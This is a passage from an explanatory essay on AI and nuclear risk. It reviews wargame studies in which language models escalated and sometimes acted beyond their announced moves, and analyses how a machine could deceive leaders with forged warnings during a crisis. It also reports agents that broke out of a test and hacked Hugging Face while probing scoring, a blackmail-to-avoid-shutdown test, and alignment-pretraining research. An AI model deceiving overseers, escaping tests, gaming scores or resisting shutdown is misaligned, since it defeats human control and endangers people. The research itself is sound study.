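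The distinction between taking control and causing extinction is sound, but Germany already had an army in the Netherlands when the Dutch surrendered. A machine without soldiers or robots might find it harder to turn a surrender into lasting control. The example is also a better argument for threats than for war. If a small amount of destruction can make a country surrender, a machine that wants power should copy Colossus and keep the cities, factories and workers it has won.

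According to the Observatory, the full RAND report treats two nuclear routes as serious risks. In the first, *manipulation*, an AI uses deception and disinformation to influence people with the authority to use nuclear weapons. In the second, *seizure*, it gains unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND doubts whether either could cause human extinction, and Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A smaller nuclear war could start by accident, as *The Machine Beneath* imagines, even if no AI had an objective of its own.

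### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several research teams have had real AI systems make the decisions in imaginary nuclear crises. These systems are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions or play a role. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight countries over 14 days. A single model played all eight, and each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten simulations of each.

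Four of the models had been trained on human feedback, which makes a model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. Nuclear attacks made up between zero and 0.21 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without that training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All five models built up their armed forces, even when the simulation began without a conflict. Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept, and these models are now well out of date.

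In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an action and secretly chose one, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

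In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear moves, so threats didn't work very well, though frightened people might give in to Colossus more often than these models gave in to each other.

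All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action one or more steps below it, and a simulated accident raised that action to all-out war. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Payne's counts include the effects of accidents, so some of the tactical nuclear strikes may also have been unintended.

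GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't completely separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Still, the result is a reason not to declare a model safe based on tests without time pressure.

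In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked simpler questions but repeated them many more times. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or conflict. The researchers varied the wording and the country, then put each question to eight models five times, producing 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state by choosing one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

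The two recent studies seem to disagree badly. Payne found nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, while Jensen and colleagues found it in under 2 per cent of single answers. Part of the difference comes from counting, since each of Payne's games had about 31 choices on average. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games with 31 choices would include it. The rest of the gap probably arose because Payne's models had an opponent to beat and earlier moves to answer, and because the studies mostly used different models.

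### Why escalation in a game doesn't show a motive

The researchers gave the models their aims in these experiments, so a model that played an aggressive leader convincingly hasn't shown any wish for war. Payne had the models play leaders with personalities and something to lose. In one game, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. Rivera and colleagues didn't tell their models that they were in a simulation, but gave each country a history and goals, some of which conflicted.

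The experiments also can't show self-preservation, because a model would keep running as before even if the imaginary government it played fell.

The answers were also often unstable. Jensen and colleagues found that all five responses to an identical escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts but not others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, so a few changes are expected, and a model could still have a weak general tendency towards escalation. But a model with a firm desire for war should give more consistent advice.

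Changing the country affected the models' choices more than adding a sentence about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. They may be reproducing how their training data portrays each government, or taking real differences in policy into account. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues can't say which explanation is right and have no answers from human experts to compare with the models'.

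Training text might also explain some of the escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, so models may have learned that bias. They didn't test this. Payne suggests that models may similarly have learned to treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable, as much Cold War writing did. He also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

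The results still matter, because a war caused by a model's bad advice would do the same harm whether or not the model wanted it. The games also showed that a model can mislead an opponent when the game rewards it, an ability a manipulative machine would need. At low levels of escalation, Claude usually did what it had announced, but at the nuclear levels its actions went further than its announcements in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. This doesn't show that the model would set out to start a war.

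In a better test of motive, researchers would give a model a job unconnected with war and let it discover that its operators planned to shut it down. The model could do nothing or choose among several ways to survive, including hiding and starting a conflict. Researchers could then vary the wording, the country and the order of the options to see whether its choice stayed the same. If it repeatedly chose war when an easier escape was available, hostility would become a more plausible explanation.

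## Why the leaders believe the machine, and whether real leaders would

A machine that wanted a nuclear war would still need people to start it, unless it could seize the weapons. The stories make this easier by limiting what leaders can check, how long they have and whom they can ask. Most of them combine several of these devices:

| Device | Where it appears | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One source for all information | *The Defenders*, *WarGames*, the submarine in *Dead Reckoning* | Leaves nothing to compare with the machine's account |
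| A short deadline | *WarGames*, *Peace Walker*, *The Final Reckoning*, *The Machine Beneath* | Makes checking look more dangerous than acting |
| An existing crisis | *The Machine Beneath*, *Artificial Escalation*, *Terminator 3*, *AI 2027* | Makes an attack, or a risky remedy, seem reasonable |
| A record of success | Asimov's Machines, *Terminator 2*, *The Machine Beneath*, *AI 2027* | Gives leaders a good reason to stop checking |
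| Secrecy | Asimov's Machines, *The Defenders*, *Terminator 3*, Clymer's U3, *AI 2027* | Keeps leaders from suspecting the machine |
| Forged voices | *Dead Reckoning* | Makes it useless to call a colleague |
| Human helpers | *Peace Walker*, *The Final Reckoning*, Clymer's U3 | Gets things done that the machine can't do itself |

The time a plot spans largely determines which devices it needs. General Beringer has only minutes, so WOPR's pictures have to convince him only until he gives an order. The officials in *AI 2027* have years to check Agent-5, so the story depends on its good record and hidden goals. One telephone call may be enough to expose a quick deception, but a good record is harder to dispute because most of the advice behind it really was good. A machine with such a record could still lie once, when the stakes were highest.

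A deadline keeps leaders from checking the warning, but it also leaves the machine no time to answer their doubts.

### Why the plots build a crisis first

A nuclear warning on a quiet day is hard to believe, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much difference a crisis makes. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning × *L*

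*L* is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the warning is if an attack is under way than if it isn't. Suppose *L* is 1,000, which would make the warning very strong evidence. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Chance of an attack before the warning | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | About 1 to 100 | About 1% |
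| Severe crisis | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | About 53 to 1 | About 98% |

In a crisis, a warning should leave a leader almost sure of an attack, even if the same warning on a quiet day should leave the leader almost sure that there is none. A machine therefore doesn't need better forgeries if it can wait for a crisis or cause one. It is reasonable to assume that a crisis makes an attack more likely. According to Kimball, most nuclear and military analysts think a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would be more likely to develop out of a regional war than to begin with a single unexplained missile.

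But a leader also has to ask where the 1 in 20 figure came from. In *WarGames*, WOPR created the crisis. If Beringer treats the crisis and the missiles on his screen as separate reasons to believe in the attack, he is counting evidence from the same unreliable source twice. Agent-5 similarly prepares the American generals with months of warnings about Chinese weapons.

Something like this happened in the Soviet Union without a deceitful machine. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results made that belief look like a finding and contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

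Agreement between channels can be misleading too. Suppose a satellite and a radar make their mistakes independently, and each has an *L* of 1,000. Their combined readings would be a million times likelier under a real attack, which would raise even the quiet-day probability to about 91 per cent. Officers are right to look for a second sensor. But if one machine controls both, the radar will show whatever the satellite showed, so the second reading multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability of an attack stays at about 1 per cent.

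The leader should also allow for the possibility that the machine is lying. If the chance of a lie is 1 in 100, and a lying machine would certainly show an attack, then *L* can't be higher than 100, however many screens show the same thing. Even in the severe crisis, the chance that the attack is real would be no more than about 84 per cent, so a leader who retaliated would run about a one-in-six risk of starting a war when there had been no attack. If the chance of a lie were 1 in 10, the maximum would fall to about 34 per cent.

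Secrecy is valuable to the machine because leaders who have never considered that it might lie will use a value of *L* that is far too high. Leaders who have considered it should be more suspicious during a crisis, because that is when a forgery is most likely to work.

### Whether people follow a machine that is wrong

Leaders should use Bayes' rule to decide how much weight to give the machine's evidence, but *automation bias* could lead them to give it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this bias in a military setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were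 right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their first answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. But this part of the study measured how often people switched, and switching is sensible when the first answer is wrong. The average participant got fewer than three of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

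A later study separates correct switches from mistaken ones. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where careful looking could reveal the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. The totals behind these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, a cadet had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and a member of the public about 18 per cent.

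Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, although the model controls for that.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the groups' distrust. The totals roughly match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so they seem to include people who kept their first answer because the AI had agreed with it.

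People using real weapons have both rejected correct information from a machine and trusted errors. In 1988, the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the reading and shot the plane down. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame both the machine and the soldiers' established practice of relying on its automated settings.

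The experiments also support the stories' assumption that leaders trust a machine with a good record. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser is sensible unless it can pass the tests and still deceive, as Agent-5's tool does. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A machine that planned to deceive leaders once would therefore have good reason to be reliable until then.

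None of these participants was much like a president. Most of the cadets were in their early twenties, and they took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They could also compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas a president can't look at the missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe the task as one for fairly junior military staff, not for people in the White House. But the president depends on junior staff, such as the teams who have to rate a missile warning within minutes. Their work is much closer to this experiment, and a machine that fooled them might not have to fool the president separately.

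The researchers also couldn't test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. A hostile machine could exploit such a failure by hiding an attack, or by hiding evidence that would clear a suspected enemy.

There is evidence about more senior officers' attitudes to AI, but not about their mistakes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about using AI for strategic decisions. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that American service members questioned the benefits of working with AI in an imaginary war against a near-equal power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical features, how effective they thought it was, and how it was regulated. Their scepticism is encouraging, but an officer who is sceptical in a survey might behave differently with a few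 minutes to decide.

### Whether a machine could argue a leader into war

The idea of AI as a trusted adviser on nuclear decisions is older than today's chatbots. A 2018 RAND Corporation report by Andrew Lohn and Edward Geist discussed it, the same year *The Machine Beneath* was published. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the report among several works that warn about automation bias. Leaders at the time might have trusted such an adviser for its calculations, but early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and one built to debate couldn't match professional debaters.

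That has changed, at least in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe four experiments with 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026 that was later revised. In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

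The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

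The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had also received about eight hours of coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner's claims were false.

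This should worry any leader who uses an AI to prepare for a decision, because the AI could be very convincing without being right. But a launch decision would be a poor setting for this kind of persuasion. A president with about seven minutes, spent listening to a briefing, can't read thousands of words. The president's advisers would also be in the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

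The stakes were also far lower. Moving someone 13 points on a scale about domestic policy is very different from getting them to order a nuclear attack. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. This shows that the AI can influence what people do as well as what they say, but the experiment tested this only when people had at most £1 to lose.

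The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. This would make no difference if a war began the same afternoon as the conversation, but a slow campaign like Agent-5's would have to keep renewing its influence through its daily conversations with officials. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

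### Whether politicians give in to an automated threat

A machine that relies on coercion, as Colossus does, needs people to believe its threats, but they don't have to trust its advice. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people react to an enemy's automated nuclear weapons. They compare a nuclear standoff to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer, as the president does in *Colossus*, might work the same way.

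In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons, with the launch either decided by Putin or triggered automatically by an AI.

In a survey of 800 members of the British public, respondents put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin also rose, from 10.9 to 20 per cent. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer clearly affected whether they wanted to give in.

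The third survey covered 117 members of the British Parliament, the participants in these experiments who come closest to heads of state. They thought a threat was hardly more likely to be carried out if it was automated (39.1 per cent against 38.5), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

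The result makes Colossus's success a little more believable, since some politicians would apparently retreat from a machine they don't think is any more likely to fire. But the MPs were answering a survey, with no lives at stake. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on, so the MPs didn't have to decide whether to believe it. And the machine was carrying out Putin's orders. We can therefore learn little from the study about how a leader would react to a machine with demands of its own, or to a warning from the leader's own side.

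### What makes real leaders harder or easier to deceive

The best protection against a false warning is to have many people and instruments check it, as the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 showed. The cadets' results suggest that training might also help. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the more optimistic scholars argue that AI itself could make deception or error less likely if it improved the accuracy of early warning and gave leaders more time.

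But a leader in a real crisis could be short of help as well as time. Kimball points out that in *A House of Dynamite*, the vice president, the national security adviser and senior State Department officials are missing from the emergency call. He thinks real officials might also be distracted or distraught, might not hear every option, and might be unable to reach the enemy's leaders. He also thinks a cyberattack could hide where a missile came from, which would make *provoked retaliation* easier.

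Militaries are also using AI for more of their analysis. According to Kahn and colleagues, American commanders made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. It gave them targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. Before that war, an American unit of 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These are conventional attacks, and a smaller staff doesn't mean anyone has been deceived. But if far fewer people handle the raw information, fewer of them might notice that something is wrong with the machine's version of it.

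Kimball says that some nuclear-armed states are adding AI to their command and early warning systems, and he warns that it could distort information or create false confidence. The risk would depend largely on which data the AI handled. If it analysed only the satellite data, the radar would still provide a check. If the same AI processed both sets of data before anyone saw them, the leader would have no independent source to check it against.

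A false attack on an ordinary day would therefore probably fail, even if the forgery were good. The danger is greater in a real crisis, when officers have relied on the same AI for years and it has nearly always been right. The experiments don't show how often deception would work even then, because nobody has tested experienced warning crews, let alone a head of state, with a false nuclear attack they believed was real.

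### What governments have promised about human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China, France, Britain and the United States had all made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command as of May 2025. Their list doesn't include Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system. In November 2025, Kimball said the United States and China agreed that AI should never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear attack.

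If automated threats are more effective, a government might want to automate its weapons to gain an advantage in a crisis, as Schwartz and Horowitz fear. A government that kept these commitments couldn't build Colossus or let WOPR replace the missile crews.

But these promises, like the weapons rules that EARS would satisfy, still allow a general like Beringer to make the decision himself based on what a machine shows him.

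Other international efforts come closer to this problem, although they deal with military AI in general. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on its responsible use, which urges them to train personnel to understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias. A draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 also called for measures against automation bias. Training might make an officer more willing to question a warning, but the officer would still need a way to check it. A nuclear commitment could provide one by requiring that at least one warning channel reach the president without going through the same AI as the others.

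## Effects on governments, public opinion and AI models

President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in 1983, President Joe Biden saw *Dead Reckoning* in 2023, and each later signed an order about the technology in the film. Journalists have reported how both men reacted, but it is harder to tell whether the films changed either policy, because officials were already worried about the problems the orders addressed. There is less evidence about how these stories affect voters. Researchers have also run controlled experiments to test whether text about dangerous machines makes AI models behave worse.

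### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, which links to the Reagan Library's list of films he watched. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. In an extract published by Barnes & Noble, Reagan summarises the plot for his advisers, then asks General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey answers that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question led to memos, working groups and studies, and fifteen months later to a directive known as NSDD-145.

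Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (The White House, 1984) on 17 September 1984. The policy put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of security standards for American computer systems and networks, according to MIT Technology Review (2016).

Later writers have shortened the story and made the film's role sound more certain. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the episode one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. An Associated Press film guide, ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), credits Reagan's question with early safeguards for government computers. Neither independently confirms Kaplan's account, because New America cites him and the film guide links to a review of his book.

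Officials had other reasons to act. Kaplan traces the worry back to 1967, when Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned that computers on a network would be hard to secure. Ware later advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*, so his warning reached, through the film, a president who apparently hadn't heard it. Foreign spying was another reason. An undated version of the directive held by the CIA calls for a coordinated defence against "the hostile intelligence threat". In October 1983, Congress's auditors at GAO testified in *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* that agencies risked losing more data as they moved their records onto computers, and they called for a comprehensive policy. Later GAO testimony also cites a House subcommittee's April 1984 report on computer security.

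The CIA's catalogue dates one 12-page version of the text, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), to 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had written most of a national policy within three months of the screening, which would be easier to explain if they had started before it. But catalogue dates can be wrong, and the president's interest could also have sped up an existing draft. The film probably did more to bring the subject to Reagan's attention than to determine what the directive said.

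In 1984, a US House committee reporting on a computer crime bill mentioned *WarGames* and described the film's automatic dialling as realistic.

NSDD-145 lasted less than six years. Under the directive, the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which extended protection beyond military and diplomatic secrets. Congress then considered its own bill. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) stated that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The bill passed and gave a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, responsibility for the government's unclassified civilian systems. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive on 5 July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

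The film's best-documented effect on policy has little to do with machines that mislead generals. The directive dealt with break-ins like David Lightman's, and Reagan's question was also about break-ins, according to Kaplan. The directive did not cover McKittrick's replacement of the missile crews, or whether a war simulation should be able to reach NORAD's screens.

### Biden and *Dead Reckoning*

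On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, Josh Boak of the Associated Press reported that the president had watched *Dead Reckoning*, whose villain is an AI called the Entity, at Camp David. His source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched it with him. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

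Reed is a good witness because he was in the room, but he didn't say that the film had changed the order or that Biden had asked for anything because of it. The same report gives more ordinary reasons for Biden's concern. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and he had learned that software could imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording.

The dates also make it unlikely that the film prompted the work. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. Nine days later, the White House announced voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order.

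The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. It treated nuclear weapons mainly as something AI might help people build, not as something an AI might trick a president into using. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The evidence that a film affected the government is stronger for Reagan than for Biden. Reagan asked a question because of a film, and his staff had to find the answer. Nobody has identified anything that Biden's staff did because he watched *Dead Reckoning*.

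### Whether viewers of killer-robot films oppose killer robots

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked for an effect on ordinary citizens. They surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and asked which films about frightening armed AI they had seen. As an experiment, they also reminded some respondents, chosen at random, of popular culture before asking for their opinions.

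People who had seen more of these films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. The reminder strengthened this pattern among people who consumed the most science fiction but didn't noticeably change anyone else's views.

The first result is an association. The films may have made viewers more wary of armed machines, but people who already distrust the military's machines may choose films in which one goes wrong. Age, sex and politics could also affect both a person's taste in films and their views on weapons. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

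The second result is better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers chose at random who received the reminder, but it shows only the effect of a reminder. Respondents who think of *The Terminator* just before answering may give more weight to a view they already held. To find out whether the films create such views, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch one, then question them weeks later.

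The survey was also about weapons that pick their own targets, so it doesn't measure what viewers think about a machine that advises a president or controls a warning screen. A person could oppose such weapons but see no danger in that kind of machine.

### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Associated Press article carried by the radio station WTOP describes "Skynet Day" as new shorthand for 22 July, when news of the attack frightened people around the world. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

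The article says that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", but it presents Cameron's story as more and more like a forecast. It also shows that officials have used his vocabulary since at least 2016, when General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning that machines might make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. After reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, a Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name.

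The *Terminator* comparison is a poor fit for the agents' apparent motive in the July attack. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. That makes them more like WOPR, which was trying to win a game, than like Skynet. Anyone who took the comparison literally would look for a machine that wanted to survive, and might not ask what the test had rewarded.

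The choice of film also affected what two journalists worried about that September, after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies. In NPR's *Cineplexity*, a radio discussion of films, Scott Detrow said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years. To him, its lesson was that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. He didn't think AI was anywhere close to taking over nuclear silos, but he was amazed that nobody in power was objecting to steps in that direction.

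His colleague Geoff Brumfiel, who reports on both nuclear weapons and AI, preferred *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust and then leaves him to die. By the end, the audience realises that it never knew what the robot was thinking. That reminded Brumfiel of the Hugging Face attack, in which about 1,200 agents coordinated through strange messages and did things nobody had told them to do. He said he didn't know what to make of the insiders' warnings and wasn't sure that "we're headed for 'The Terminator' scenario just yet".

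Brumfiel's choice suits the July attack better, because investigators had to work out what the agents were doing from what the agents had written. It is also closer to the problem facing a leader who has relied on an AI's advice for years.

### Misdirected attention, or a risk made easier to grasp

Critics often complain that such stories misrepresent AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales in which AI develops a will to survive, takes resources and manipulates people reveal more about us than about language models. The history of *WarGames* offers some support, because the public remembers a computer that nearly starts a war, while the government responded by acting to protect computers from intruders. A viewer who expects a hostile machine may also see nothing wrong with a helpful one like EARS in *The Machine Beneath*.

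Defenders of these stories usually reply that people don't act on a danger they can't picture. Cameron made a similar argument when he defended putting nuclear war in an action film, and some AI researchers agree with him about the need for drama. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, once tested models in an invented situation where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The quotation is evidence of what the researchers intended, but it doesn't show that the exercise gave any policymaker a more accurate view.

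Both sides can be right, because a story can draw attention to a danger while explaining it badly. The effect depends largely on whether leaders check the story. Reagan asked whether the film was realistic and waited a week for the general to find out, so the film's mistakes did little harm. A leader who assumed the plot was accurate could prepare for the wrong threat.

### How stories could make a model behave badly

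The blackmail test also raised the question of where a model would learn to blackmail anyone. One possible source is stories about AI.

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of its training text. When a developer tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it has to predict what an AI assistant would do. Much of its training text on that subject comes from science fiction and from essays about how AI might go wrong. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that AI models behave badly partly because their training text describes AIs behaving badly. "Misalignment" here means acting on aims that a model's developers wouldn't want it to have.

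Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Each read about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The researchers compared four versions:

- One read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
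- One read the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter caught about 9 per cent of the documents.
- One read the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly, which made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- One read the ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

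Other AI models wrote the extra documents in the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. They based one question on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model could make the successor follow its developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model itself. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and described situations the documents didn't cover, so the researchers could test whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations.

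Developers also give commercial models post-training, which teaches them to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues therefore gave all four versions the same post-training, using about two million example conversations and then more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer.

| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
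|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column shows results for models that the researchers told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer 13 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

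The good documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. Models trained on them scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. Removing discussion of AI helped less than adding good examples, so a developer worried about *The Terminator* would do better to add good examples than to remove every copy of the script from the training data.

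The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They raised the share of misaligned answers only from 45 to 51 per cent on the article questions, and not at all on the textbook ones. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so both figures could come from a model with no strong leaning either way.

After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training.

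The result changed when the researchers added the documents about bad AIs only near the end of the first stage of training. The share of misaligned answers to the article questions rose to between 67 and 74 per cent, well above chance, and was still about 42 per cent after post-training. Text about bad AIs can therefore do lasting harm, at least in a small model trained on a lot of it late in the first stage.

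### What the experiment means for nuclear fiction

Tice and colleagues studied writing about AI in general. Their filter removed fiction, research and commentary, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction. No two versions of the model differed only in how many stories about nuclear war they were trained on.

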